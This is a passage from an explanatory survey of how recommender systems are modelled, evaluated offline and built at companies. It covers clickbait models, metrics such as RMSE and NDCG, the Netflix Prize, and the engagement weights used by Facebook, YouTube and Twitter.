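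Producers can respond to the weights, for example by writing a misleading headline to get clicks. A producer's utility is the probability of coming first minus the cost of such manipulation. Milli and colleagues find these effects when the company uses the best weights for each group:

| Change in an action | User's utility | Average utility of producers |
|---|---|---|
| More value-faithful | Rises | Rises |
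| Noisier | Falls | Can rise or fall |
| Harder to manipulate | No change | Rises |

Both producers face the same costs, so they put equal effort into manipulation, their efforts cancel out, and the user is unaffected. The producers still pay for that effort, so they save money when the ranking puts more weight on actions that are hard to manipulate. Noise has a mixed effect on producers because they have little reason to manipulate a ranking that is mostly luck, or one so precise that a small boost would not change the order.

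If manipulation were easier for the producer of the worse item, the producers' efforts would no longer cancel out, and easily manipulated actions would harm the user. Milli and colleagues also point out that their result would not hold if producers' efforts improved the items.

They then applied the rule to records of about 70 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook. The test used only 2017 data on links with at least 100,000 views in a month, and covered six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The researchers estimated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The data included no direct measure of benefit, so they counted a "love" as one unit of benefit and valued every other reaction at its correlation with "love".

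The calculated weights produced more benefit, by this measure, than weights based on faithfulness alone or the weights Facebook reportedly used at the time. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-rated websites. The benefit result depends on treating "love" as a sign of what people want on reflection, though people can love a heart-warming story that is false. The results about misinformation and website quality are more informative, because neither was part of the definition of benefit. But the test ranked the links the same way for everyone, and the records could not show how publishers would have responded to the new weights.

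### Creators who choose between quality and tricks

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators improve their items as well as manipulate the ranking. Each of two or more creators makes one item, choosing its quality, x, and its amount of tricks, y, such as clickbait or outrage. In a simple version of the model:

user's utility = x − y/t + α

engagement = x + y

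creator's cost = x + γy

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, and α is the baseline utility a user gets from an item made with no effort. γ is the cost of tricks relative to quality, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The platform sets aside items that would give the user negative utility and recommends the most engaging of the rest. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their item, minus the cost of making it. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator could do better by being the only one to change strategy.

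In one model, if all users have the same tolerance and the baseline utility is positive, users are provably worse off at equilibrium under ranking by engagement than under random recommendation. If the baseline utility is zero or negative, users get zero utility under both.

The reason is easiest to see when tricks take no effort. Let t = 2 and α = 1. A creator whose item has a quality of 0.5 can add tricks up to y = 3 before the user's utility falls to zero. If she stops at 2, a rival with the same quality can go to 3 and win the recommendation. Competition therefore pushes every creator to the limit, and users get zero utility. Under random recommendation, neither quality nor tricks helps a creator, so creators supply neither, and users get the baseline utility of 1.

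The comparison favors random recommendation because the random method in the model leaves out every item that would give the user negative utility, which a real platform cannot do reliably. Users in the model also know exactly how good an item is before they open it, whereas real clickbait misleads people and could leave them with negative utility. The theorem requires that items made without effort are still worth something, so it would not apply to medical advice if careless advice is worse than none.

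With two types of user, the result can go either way. Immorlica and colleagues show this in a version of their model that borrows moreishness and span from Kleinberg and colleagues. Users there differ in how much they gain from an item compared with what else they could do, so that t = (v − W)/W. If W = 1, the utility formula becomes:

user's utility = t(1 + x) − y

The paper's example in which engagement does better requires the two types to be fairly close together, while its example in which random recommendation does better requires them to be far apart. In an invented illustration, Ana has t = 0.1, and Ben gains more from each item and so tolerates more tricks. One creator aims an item at Ana with x = 0.6 and y = 0.16, which gives her zero utility and has an engagement of 0.76. A rival aims an item at Ben that has no quality and as many tricks as he will accept.

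| Ben's t | Engagement of the rival's item | Item Ben sees | Ben's utility | Ben's utility from an item made without effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The one aimed at Ana | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | The rival's | 0 | 1 |

When Ben is similar to Ana, competition for her attention gives him an item with some quality and few tricks. He gains 0.14, which is more than the 0.1 Ana loses. When Ben is very different from Ana, the rival can beat that item with tricks alone. At a real equilibrium creators vary their items at random, so these two items show only why the distance between the types matters.

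When all users in the model are identical, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what people consume, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them. They also construct a case with many different types of user in which ranking by quality produces more engagement than ranking by engagement does.

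The model predicts that items with more tricks will usually have higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, measuring tricks by how angry a tweet's author seemed and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. This is poor evidence for the model, because the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes.

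Ranking by predicted response does not always make creators behave worse. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models people who hide their real tastes in their posts to become popular. If the platform shows each post to viewers whose own tastes match its content, authors no longer gain by pretending, so they post what they like.

### Users who try to steer the feed

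Ana could also respond by refusing items she does not want the system to learn from. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how patient she would have to be. In his model, which builds on the two-sided user, the deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item and the impulsive side decides for how long.

Suppose that Ana gets a reward of 10 from gardening videos and 8 from celebrity gossip, but gossip holds her for twice as long. A system that maximises engagement will show her gossip unless she refuses it often enough, and each refusal costs her the 8 she would have enjoyed. If most other users are happy with gossip, so that the system shows it by default, steering is worthwhile only if the number of steps she plans ahead is greater than:

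r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the reward from the item she prefers and r(a) is the reward from the tempting one. Ana has to plan more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 steps ahead. If gossip gave her a reward of 9, she would have to plan more than 10 steps ahead. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, although she then has less to gain at each step.

Shirali then adds a button that lets the user signal disinterest but takes a little effort to press. If pressing it reduces Ana's reward by 1, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button helps because Ana can signal what she wants without refusing every gossip video. The model assumes that she knows her own rewards and that the system has already learned how users like her behave. If the system ignored or misread the signal, her effort would be wasted.

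### Recommendations that change what users want

In the models so far, the user's tastes stay the same. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how recommended content could change users' opinions over time. It discusses the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, in which people influence one another but stay partly attached to their original opinions. A simple rule of this kind, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

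next opinion = 0.1 × original opinion + 0.8 × current opinion + 0.1 × recommended opinion

Suppose Ana's opinion starts at 0.2 and her feed always shows her posts at 0.8. Her opinion moves to 0.26 after one round and eventually settles at 0.5. If she then stops reading the posts, and their weight in the formula is added to that of her current opinion, her opinion gradually returns to 0.2.

*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) studies users who notice this drift in their opinions and dislike it. A user who keeps clicking at the same rate can end up with negative utility if she cares enough about her original opinion. If she clicks less and less, her opinion returns to where it started, but she eventually gets nothing from the feed. If she instead adjusts her clicking to keep the drift below a limit, she can still enjoy some of the content. *Reactive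 Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this approach to users in a social network.

Once preferences change, it is unclear which ones should define utility. If Ana has moved to 0.5, a feed of posts at 0.5 suits her present opinion perfectly and her original one badly. In models of users who resist drift, the original opinion is the standard. This is reasonable if a feed has pushed someone towards extreme views, but less so if she changed her mind because of good evidence, which also counts as drift. A model can include both opinions, but someone has to decide which one to use when measuring utility.

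People may also be discovering tastes they already had. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a consumer must learn her own preferences from what a provider offers her. After each new experience, she compares her enjoyment with what she expected and revises her beliefs about similar things. She learns her tastes if the experiences are varied enough, but if they are too alike, she may never correct a mistaken belief, and her choices will keep confirming it. A company that looked only at her behaviour would see stable preferences in both cases.

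### From possibility to size

A single consistent example is enough to refute the claim that maximising engagement always serves users, but it cannot show how often or how badly the claim fails, because modellers choose its numbers. For instance, the 53.4% gain in the model by Besbes and colleagues comes partly from setting the benefit of popular items at 1.

A model's assumptions can also rule out a gap between engagement and users' welfare. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) studies how to reward creators and uses engagement as a proxy for welfare. A user's utility in that model equals the quality of what she consumes, so the model cannot show such a gap. In *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), by contrast, the platform ranks items by its estimates of users' preferences, but users' utility depends on their true preferences, so errors in the estimates can harm them. Both are reasonable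 simplifications for studying competition between creators, but neither is evidence about how large the gap is on a real platform.

Some of the missing numbers could be measured. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they had wanted to spend. If people like Ana wanted five items on average and watched nine, the four extra items would imply a moreishness of 0.8. Companies could also check whether satisfaction keeps rising with session length, or whether the number of visitors falls as sessions get longer. Outside researchers have measured gaps between what people choose and what they say they want, but few of those measurements correspond directly to a quantity in these models.

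During Facebook's two-year trial of a formula with fewer quality terms, activity first rose and later fell. This resembles the table in which Ana watches more and then quits, but it does not confirm that model. The model assumes that Ana foresees her sessions perfectly, so she would leave at once. The delay of many months in Facebook's trial suggests that people learn slowly or that something else drove them away.

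Such an experiment also cannot test the models of creators. If only a small share of users see the new formula, creators have little reason to change what they make, so the experiment will not measure any harm or benefit from their response. Companies could experiment on creators instead, but Milli and colleagues warn that it is hard to keep these experiments from interfering with those already running on users.

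## Tests on stored data: what is recorded and how success is scored

Offline evaluation tests a recommender on stored records. It costs little to run, it exposes nobody to a bad ranking, and other researchers can repeat it on the same records. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 70% of published studies tested recommenders this way. Offline tests use real behaviour, unlike mathematical models, which use invented numbers, but people have already decided which behaviour to record, which records to keep and what counts as a good prediction.

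### Behaviour instead of judgements

A company could ask people what they think of each video, but according to lecture slides from Stanford University (2020), this works badly because people can't be bothered to answer. The slides give finishing a YouTube video as an example of an action that implies a high rating. YouTube trained on completed views, which were far more plentiful than thumbs or survey answers. Little-watched videos had hardly any thumbs or survey answers, so a model trained on those could not have recommended them well (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016, *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*). The choice therefore helped people who make or enjoy obscure videos, but it also counted every finished video as a success, whether or not the viewer was glad to have watched it.

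Results also depend on which behaviour is measured. YouTube's ranking model predicted watch time because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. YouTube later wrote on its blog that views dropped by 20% as soon as it took watch time into account. It kept the change but then added surveys, because people can regret the time they spend watching.

Records of behaviour can also reveal traits that nobody recorded, which may explain the complaints about race and Netflix's thumbnails that spread on Twitter in October 2018. Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) describes a thumbnail for *Like Father* that showed two Black supporting actors instead of the film's two white stars. Other users reported artwork that prominently featured Black actors for *Sierra Burgess Is a Loser* and *The Good Cop*, and Quartz's *Why are black Netflix viewers seeing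 ads showing minor black characters* reports that a white user saw mostly white cast members for the same titles.

A few screenshots cannot show how common the pattern was, and Netflix would also have found it hard to measure. Not asking users their race protects their privacy, but it also prevents the company from directly comparing what it shows to people of different races.

### Whose behaviour, and towards what

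Heavy users leave the most records. Suppose Ben watches 1,000 videos while Ana watches ten. If a model learns equally from every view, Ben's taste counts a hundred times as much as hers. YouTube's engineers instead took the same number of training examples from each user, so that a small group of very active users would not dominate. They did this because it improved results with live users. Although they do not present it as a question of fairness, the choice also decides whether users or views are weighted equally.

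Users also choose what to watch or rate, which creates selection bias, and they can choose only from what they come across, which creates exposure bias. A missing record is therefore ambiguous. If Ana has never watched a video about beekeeping, she may dislike the subject or may never have come across one. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) treats the items a user has never considered as some evidence of the user's taste. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) warn that engineers cannot reliably treat a missing record as either dislike or no information. Treating it as dislike most harms items that the old recommender seldom showed.

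Position bias, the extra attention people pay to the top of a list, is older than social media feeds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, which deals with clicks on search results, drew on an eye-tracking study. In an invented example, 1,000 people receive the same list, and the first post gets 90 likes while the tenth gets 45. The first looks twice as good, but if 900 people looked at it and only 300 looked at the tenth, then 10% of those who saw the first post liked it, compared with 15% for the tenth. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many people looked at each post. If 600 people had looked at the tenth, its rate would be 7.5%, and the first post would be the better one.

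### How an offline test works

To run an offline test, an engineer hides part of the record and checks how well the recommender can predict it:

1. She takes a log of past behaviour and often removes users and items with few records.
2. She splits the log into a training part and a test part, for example everything before 1 June and everything after it.
3. The recommender learns from the training part only.
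4. For each user, it predicts the hidden ratings or ranks the items she might choose next.
5. The engineer compares the output with the hidden records and averages the score over all users.

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes tests on stored data as a way to eliminate weaker models before more expensive studies with people. If the engineer splits the log by hiding records at random, the recommender can learn from things a user did after the event it has to predict, which would be impossible in real use. YouTube's engineers got better live results from a model that predicted each user's next view than from one that predicted a randomly hidden view.

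For ratings, a common error measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² / n )

Here n is the number of hidden ratings. Squaring makes large misses count for more, so a prediction that is wrong by two stars adds four times as much as one that is wrong by one star. Suppose that two programs predict Ana's ratings of three films:

| Film | Ana's rating | Program A | Program B |
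|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Drama | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Comedy | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Program A has less than half the error of program B. But A would recommend the drama first, while B would put all three films in the right order. Much of A's advantage comes from predicting exactly how little Ana would like a comedy that neither program would recommend.

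RMSE also assumes that the step from one star to two means as much as the step from four to five. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) returns to a 2011 complaint by the engineer Xavier Amatriain that researchers treat ratings as distances when they only give an order of preference.

Most researchers now score the order of a list instead. One widely used ranking measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. In its simplest form, a list earns credit for each hidden item it contains, and the credit shrinks further down the list:

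credit for a hidden item in place i = 1 / log₂(i + 1)

An item in first place gets a credit of 1, in second place 0.63, in third place 0.5 and in seventh place 0.33. The engineer adds up the credits and divides by the highest total any list could have earned. If Ana watched two hidden videos and the recommender put them first and third, its NDCG is 1.5/1.63 = 0.92. Putting them third and seventh would give 0.83/1.63 = 0.51. The logarithmic discount is a convention. A steeper one would suit a phone that shows one video at a time, and a gentler one a page of thumbnails.

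### How copying the old recommender wins

The hidden records date from when an earlier recommender chose what people saw. Suppose a service has six videos, A to F, and Ana would enjoy A, C, E and F. Yesterday the old recommender showed her A, B and C, and she watched A and C. An engineer hides yesterday's records from two new programs and has each recommend three videos. One has learned to imitate the old recommender and returns A, B and C. The other has learned to predict what Ana enjoys and returns E, F and A.

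| New program | List | NDCG from the log | NDCG if the log held everything Ana would enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | A, B, C | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Better judge of taste | E, F, A | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The log contains no sign that Ana would enjoy E or F, so the test counts them as mistakes. An engineer who trusted the test would release the imitator. Its recommendations would then fill the next log, and the next imitator would score well too.

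Engineers can correct part of this error by giving more weight to records of items that the old recommender rarely showed. If it showed E to one user in ten, chosen at random, each view of E can count as ten. This method, called off-policy evaluation, fails when the old recommender never showed E to anyone like Ana, because there are no views to weight. Said and colleagues say the core issue is the inability to judge good items that users never saw. YouTube's engineers reduced the problem by training on all views, including those of videos embedded on other websites, so that a video people found elsewhere could still spread through recommendations.

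Another approach is to fill in the missing judgements. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) considers pooling, a method from search engine testing in which judges assess only the items most likely to affect the comparison. It uses a language model to infer users' preferences. E and F can then count towards the score, but the test uses a model's prediction of Ana's response in place of her own.

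### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings and offered a million dollars to the first team to predict a hidden set of further ratings with an RMSE 10% lower than its own software's. This meant reducing the error from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86. The contest made matrix factorisation famous. At the time, Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and customers' star ratings were one of its main sources of information about their tastes.

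The contest rewarded small reductions in average error, however complex the system that produced them. AI Engineer's *recommendation systems* summarises an account by three of the researchers, Yehuda Koren, Robert Bell and Chris Volinsky, whose entries combined many predictors instead of relying on one best model. Combining helps because different predictors make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A team that included all three won the prize in 2009.

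Netflix never used the full winning combination. Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked there, explained in 2012 that the company had adopted two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, including matrix factorisation, after adapting them to handle a growing set of billions of ratings. The extra accuracy of the later methods did not seem worth the engineering work. The product had also changed. Streaming viewers chose something to watch immediately and could abandon it after five minutes, which gave Netflix records of viewing as well as ratings. Its main task was now to choose and arrange a screen of titles.

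The prize still produced useful methods, and its hidden test set prevented teams from fitting their models to the answers. But its score could not show whether reducing the error by a hundredth of a star made the recommendations any better for users. According to Said and colleagues, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, two early recommender researchers, concluded that small changes in error were not the way to improve users' experience.

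### What studies of testing have found

Mancino and colleagues reviewed 517 papers from 2001 to 2024 and found that researchers usually filtered their data by number of records, for instance keeping only users and items with at least ten. Parajuli and colleagues point out that such filters can remove a large share of users and make results look better, because recommenders do worse on the excluded users. Newcomers, occasional users and creators with small audiences then have no influence on which model scores best.

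Offline tests also tend to favour popular items. If 300 of 1,000 hidden views went to the same ten items, a program that recommends those ten to everyone will find all 300 without using any information about individual users. Some engineers therefore make the program pick out the hidden item from among a random sample of other items, with popular items more likely to be sampled, so that popularity alone no longer identifies the hidden one.

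Parajuli and colleagues checked whether such adjustments make the tests more accurate. They needed something closer to the truth than an ordinary log, and used two unusual datasets. For MovieLens, a film-rating service, 51 users had stated their interest in films that several recommenders had suggested. For the Chinese video app Kuaishou, 1,411 users had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos, so almost no responses were missing. The researchers ranked about a hundred versions of 45 models on each service, once with an ordinary offline test and once against the fuller data. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

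τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. For films that users were very interested in, the best of the ordinary tests reached 0.29 when the researchers judged the first ten recommendations. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings agree on the order of about 65% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance. The model that did best on the fuller data came 40th in that ordinary test. On Kuaishou, every version of the ordinary test gave a negative figure, from −0.17 to −0.59, so reversing its ranking would have matched the fuller data better.

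The Kuaishou result may be partly due to records that had no usable time order and to the researchers' decision to treat the share of a video that a user watched as a rating. The researchers did not isolate the causes, and two datasets are too few to show how often such reversals happen. The fuller data also do not measure whether users benefited, because they record only what Kuaishou users watched and what MovieLens users said they would like to see.

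On MovieLens, sampling that favours popular items gave the best match for the first ten recommendations but a much worse one for the first hundred, where its τ was 0.18, compared with 0.43 for ranking all the films. An engineer therefore has to decide whether short or long lists matter before she can say which test is better.

Few researchers report enough measures to reveal such conflicts. Said and colleagues cite a review of evaluation research from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of papers used a single measure, more than 70% used three or fewer, and nearly half used a single dataset. Studies with people are even rarer. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on matching recommendations to the mix of a user's interests, and finds that 88% of the studies were offline, 8% involved user studies, and only one paper (2%) tested a live system.

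Many published improvements have also failed to hold up. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried to rerun 18 recommenders based on neural networks that had been presented at leading conferences. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and comparatively simple methods often beat six of those. A new model can look good simply because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the older models they compared it with. Even without such bias, the choice of software can change the results. Said and colleagues report that three widely used toolkits can give significantly different results for the same algorithm with matching settings, even when the algorithm only recommends the most popular items. Differences in default settings sometimes change results by more than the improvement a paper reports.

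### From offline scores to live use

A reliable offline score can still be a poor guide to how a live system will perform. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of a program that recommends the latest *Star Wars* film to a *Star Wars* fan. The recommendation is almost certainly correct but useless, because the fan already knows about the film. On YouTube, if a user has just searched for Taylor Swift, the best prediction of her next view is a video from the search results. But YouTube's engineers found that a homepage repeating those results performed very badly, so they withheld the order of her searches from the model to stop it from learning to recommend the latest search results. Like Netflix, they found that offline and live results did not always agree, so they used live experiments for the final decision.

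Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe academics' attempt to build a live system from published research. Their platform, POPROX, has emailed personalised selections of Associated Press stories to subscribers since January 2025. Many published models learn a separate set of numbers for each article, which works on a fixed dataset but not in a service whose articles are new every day.

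The team also wanted subscribers to state their level of interest in each of 14 topics. They knew of no public news dataset with such stated preferences, found no news research that used them, and noted that few offline measures assess how well a recommender respects them. They had to improvise a method, and they still judge its results largely by reading the recommendations themselves. Academic researchers mostly study the data that companies release, so a company's decision to record clicks can shape research far outside the company. Here, that left little research to help designers who wanted to give readers more say.

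### Scoring for more than one group

All the measures described so far score a recommender by what its users did or said. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) propose multistakeholder evaluation, which assesses recommendations for each group they affect. On a music service, these groups include listeners, performers, songwriters, concert venues and the company itself, and a regulator may also have an interest. Evaluators identify the groups, ask what each cares about, turn the answers into measures, and combine the measures if they need a single verdict.

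Choosing a measure already involves taking sides. Burke and colleagues imagine a performer who wants to build an audience, and suggest this measure:

audience growth = new listeners who played a recommended song to the end / existing regular listeners

Suppose recommendations bring 50 such listeners to a singer with 200 regulars, and 50,000 to a star with a million. Dividing by the existing audience gives the singer a score of 0.25 and the star 0.05. Without the division, the star would score a thousand times higher than the singer. The division makes sense for judging whether the service helps newcomers, but less sense for counting the people who found music they liked.

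Combining the measures is harder. Suppose that a company has tested three recommenders:

| Recommender | Score for listeners | Score for performers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.45 |

B is better than C for both groups, so the company can discard C without deciding whose interests matter more. Of the remaining two, A is better for one group and B for the other. Both lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no alternative would make one group better off without making another worse off.

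The company could choose between them with a weighted sum. If the listeners' score has weight w and the performers' score has weight 1 − w, A wins when w is greater than 0.75, and B wins when it is smaller. The company could instead set a minimum score for listeners and then choose the best remaining option for performers. A minimum of 0.85 selects A, and 0.80 selects B. Burke and colleagues also suggest showing experts pairs of results and training a model on their verdicts, which requires someone to choose the experts.

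A simulated shop illustrates the conflict. It recommends its most profitable items among those that meet a minimum predicted rating. With a minimum of 4.9 out of 5, few items qualify and profit is low. With a minimum of 3.0, the shop can recommend very profitable items, but customers reject many of them. Profit is highest at 4.5. A company that chooses 4.5 for this reason protects customers from poor recommendations only to the extent that doing so is profitable.

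The data for such evaluations are often missing because public datasets contain little about anyone except users. Companies also seldom discuss whose interests they weigh, although Spotify states that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations. Burke and colleagues cite research on fairness in industry which found that practitioners usually have little freedom to consult the affected groups, even when they think it would be worthwhile.

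## Company documents and source code: what the ranking formulas reward

Spotify's remark about the cost of content is a rare public statement of whose interests a company weighs. Leaked documents and published code give more detail because they sometimes include a ranking formula and its weights. They are good evidence of what people at a company decided to reward, weaker evidence of why they did so, and weaker still of the effects on users.

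### Facebook's EdgeRank

In 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which Narayanan describes in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In simplified form:

priority = affinity × weight of the item type / age of the item

Affinity was Facebook's estimate of how much a user wanted to see updates from the person who posted the item, based on signals such as whether the two had interacted recently. The type weight reflected engineers' beliefs about broad kinds of content, such as that photos were more engaging than text. Engineers set these rules by hand, without machine learning.

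In an invented example, a close friend of Ana's, with an affinity of 0.9, posted a photo six hours ago. An acquaintance, with an affinity of 0.2, posted a text update one hour ago. If photos have a weight of 2 and text has a weight of 1, the photo's priority is 0.9 × 2/6 = 0.30 and the text update's is 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.20. The feed ran roughly from newest to oldest, but a close friend's older photo could appear above an acquaintance's newer text update.

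Anyone who saw EdgeRank's weights could tell that Facebook preferred photos to text. The machine-learned system that replaced it had no weight for photos. Engineers instead weighted users' actions, such as likes and comments. If Ana engages more with photos and Ben with events, the system learns this from their records and ranks posts differently for each of them. A reader of the formula could therefore no longer see directly which content it favoured.

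### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them. Narayanan writes that clickbait thumbnails, such as sexualised images, became ubiquitous as a result. The company then changed to expected watch time:

expected watch time = probability of a click × average time watched after a click

A video that Ana ignores counts as zero, and one that she abandons after a minute counts as one minute. Suppose that she is again trying to repair a tap and YouTube has three candidates:

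| Video | Probability of a click | Time watched after a click | Expected watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 10% | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Two-minute guide | 6% | 110 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Twenty-minute padded guide | 4% | 400 seconds | 16 seconds |

Switching the ranking from clicks to watch time moves the misleading video from first place to last, as YouTube intended. But watch time, like session length, also favours the padded guide over the short one, even if nobody at YouTube intended that. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) gives the move from clicks to time as an example of a correction that may cause a new problem, since it could reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

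Measuring whether viewers finish a video can favour short videos instead. TikTok's documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and short videos are easier to finish. Narayanan suggests this might explain why videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after it dropped its length limit. His explanation is plausible, but viewers may simply like short videos.

### Meaningful social interactions

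In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He said that using social media to connect with people we care about can be good for our well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company said it aimed to show more from friends and family in the feed and less from media and brands.

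Narayanan pieced together the formula from Facebook's public descriptions and from documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. Leaving out later adjustments, such as those for variety, it was roughly:

score(u, i) = affinity(u, author) × Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

The sum is the same general formula that X uses. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported on the leaked documents, gave these points for each action:

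| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The 30 points therefore applied to a reshare where the user had added something, while a bare reshare earned 5. Facebook later reduced several weights. The Washington Post reported that in 2020 the company cut emoji reactions to 1.5 points, then cut the angry reaction to zero in September.

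To see how much these numbers matter, suppose that Ana has a 20% chance of liking a friend's photo and a 0.2% chance of resharing it. She has a 5% chance of liking an angry news post and a 2% chance of resharing it. Without the affinity term, the scores are:

| Weight on a reshare | Friend's photo | Angry news post |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
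| 1.5 | 0.20 + 0.003 ≈ 0.20 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

The news post comes first by a wide margin when a reshare has a weight of 30, but the photo comes first when the weight is 5 or 1.5. The last row shows what would happen if a reshare earned the 1.5 points that Facebook adopted for reactions. The order changes at a weight of about 8.3, so here it depends on whether Ana would add her own comment when she reshares. Her predicted behaviour is otherwise the same in every row.

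The affinity term can also change the order. If Facebook multiplied the news post's score by 0.3 because Ana has little contact with the page that published it, the score would fall from 0.65 to about 0.20, below the photo's 0.26. Narayanan reasons that a model trained on users' behaviour should already account for any preference for friends' posts. He infers from the separate term that Facebook was deliberately favouring friends and family, even if this somewhat reduced short-term engagement, in the hope of making users more satisfied in the long run.

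Facebook wanted to encourage contact between people who care about each other, so its ranking formula rewarded comments and reshares as signs of that contact. But a long comment earned 30 points whether the writer was congratulating a cousin or insulting a stranger. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan concludes that the change to the formula had the opposite of its intended effect, because divisive posts gained reach.

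The formula makes that conclusion believable because it shows how an angry post could rank above a friend's photo, but it doesn't show how often this happened. Viral posts may already have contained more misinformation before 2018, so measuring how much the new weights added would require a comparison with users who kept the old formula. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that Facebook had not published any information on whether the change improved users' well-being. The company did run experiments on related changes, including some that used posts people rated as "good for the world".

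Narayanan believes that engineers have very little control over the effects of their recommenders, but they set the exact weights and could have known that giving a reshare 30 points would favour whatever people reshare.

### From a complaint to a change in ranking

Stray and colleagues looked at how several companies had changed their recommenders to serve some value, and found that they usually took the same three steps:

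1. Designers notice a bad outcome and name a concept for it, such as clickbait.
2. They build a measure of the concept, usually by training software on examples that people have labelled.
3. They adjust the recommender to make the thing they have measured more or less common.

Engineers can carry out the third step at three points. They can add the measure to the model's training objective, favor changes that improve it when deciding what to launch, or raise, lower or remove individual items when building the feed.

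Work on clickbait shows how the second step developed. To detect clickbait, Yahoo and Facebook measured how long a reader spent on a page before returning to the feed. Facebook also compared how often people clicked on a post with how often they shared it. Most large companies now train software on posts that people have labelled as clickbait, which works better than these simple measures alone. Misinformation is harder to measure because checking a claim may require research, such as finding a witness to an event in a video. Facebook therefore relied on professional fact-checkers and user reports. It used software mainly to find near-copies of posts that the checkers had debunked, or accounts and websites that often published such material.

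Companies have followed the same steps to promote what they consider good. Twitter tried to define a healthy conversation by shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity, and built a prototype that learned from human labels. Spotify called a playlist fair if it included artists at different levels of popularity. This is easy to check, but a playlist would pass even if its little-known artists always came last, after most people had stopped listening.

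Facebook's 2018 change also fits the pattern. The concept was "meaningful", the measure was the points for comments and reshares, and the adjustment was the new ranking. Most people would support the aim of more meaningful contact, but the measure caused trouble because it counted comments in a quarrel the same way as comments in a conversation.

Stray and colleagues object that this approach is reactive, because companies tackle one problem at a time, often only after it has become widespread. It also depends on what designers notice. They are likely to name and measure problems that affect them and their friends before others, and their moral views influence what they count as a problem. More accurate labels would not correct this bias, because it enters before labelling starts.

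### Twitter's code release of 2023

Twitter published much of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". According to Fortune (2023), he presented the release as a way to get help from volunteers and to expose any "shadow banning", the secret suppression of accounts.

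The software gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. It ranked them by a weighted sum of predictions, as X's current code does. Narayanan noted in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published its engagement formula before this release. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) compares the 2023 weights with those X published in August 2026. The table adds the weights for reports, and the 2023 figure for these comes from *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

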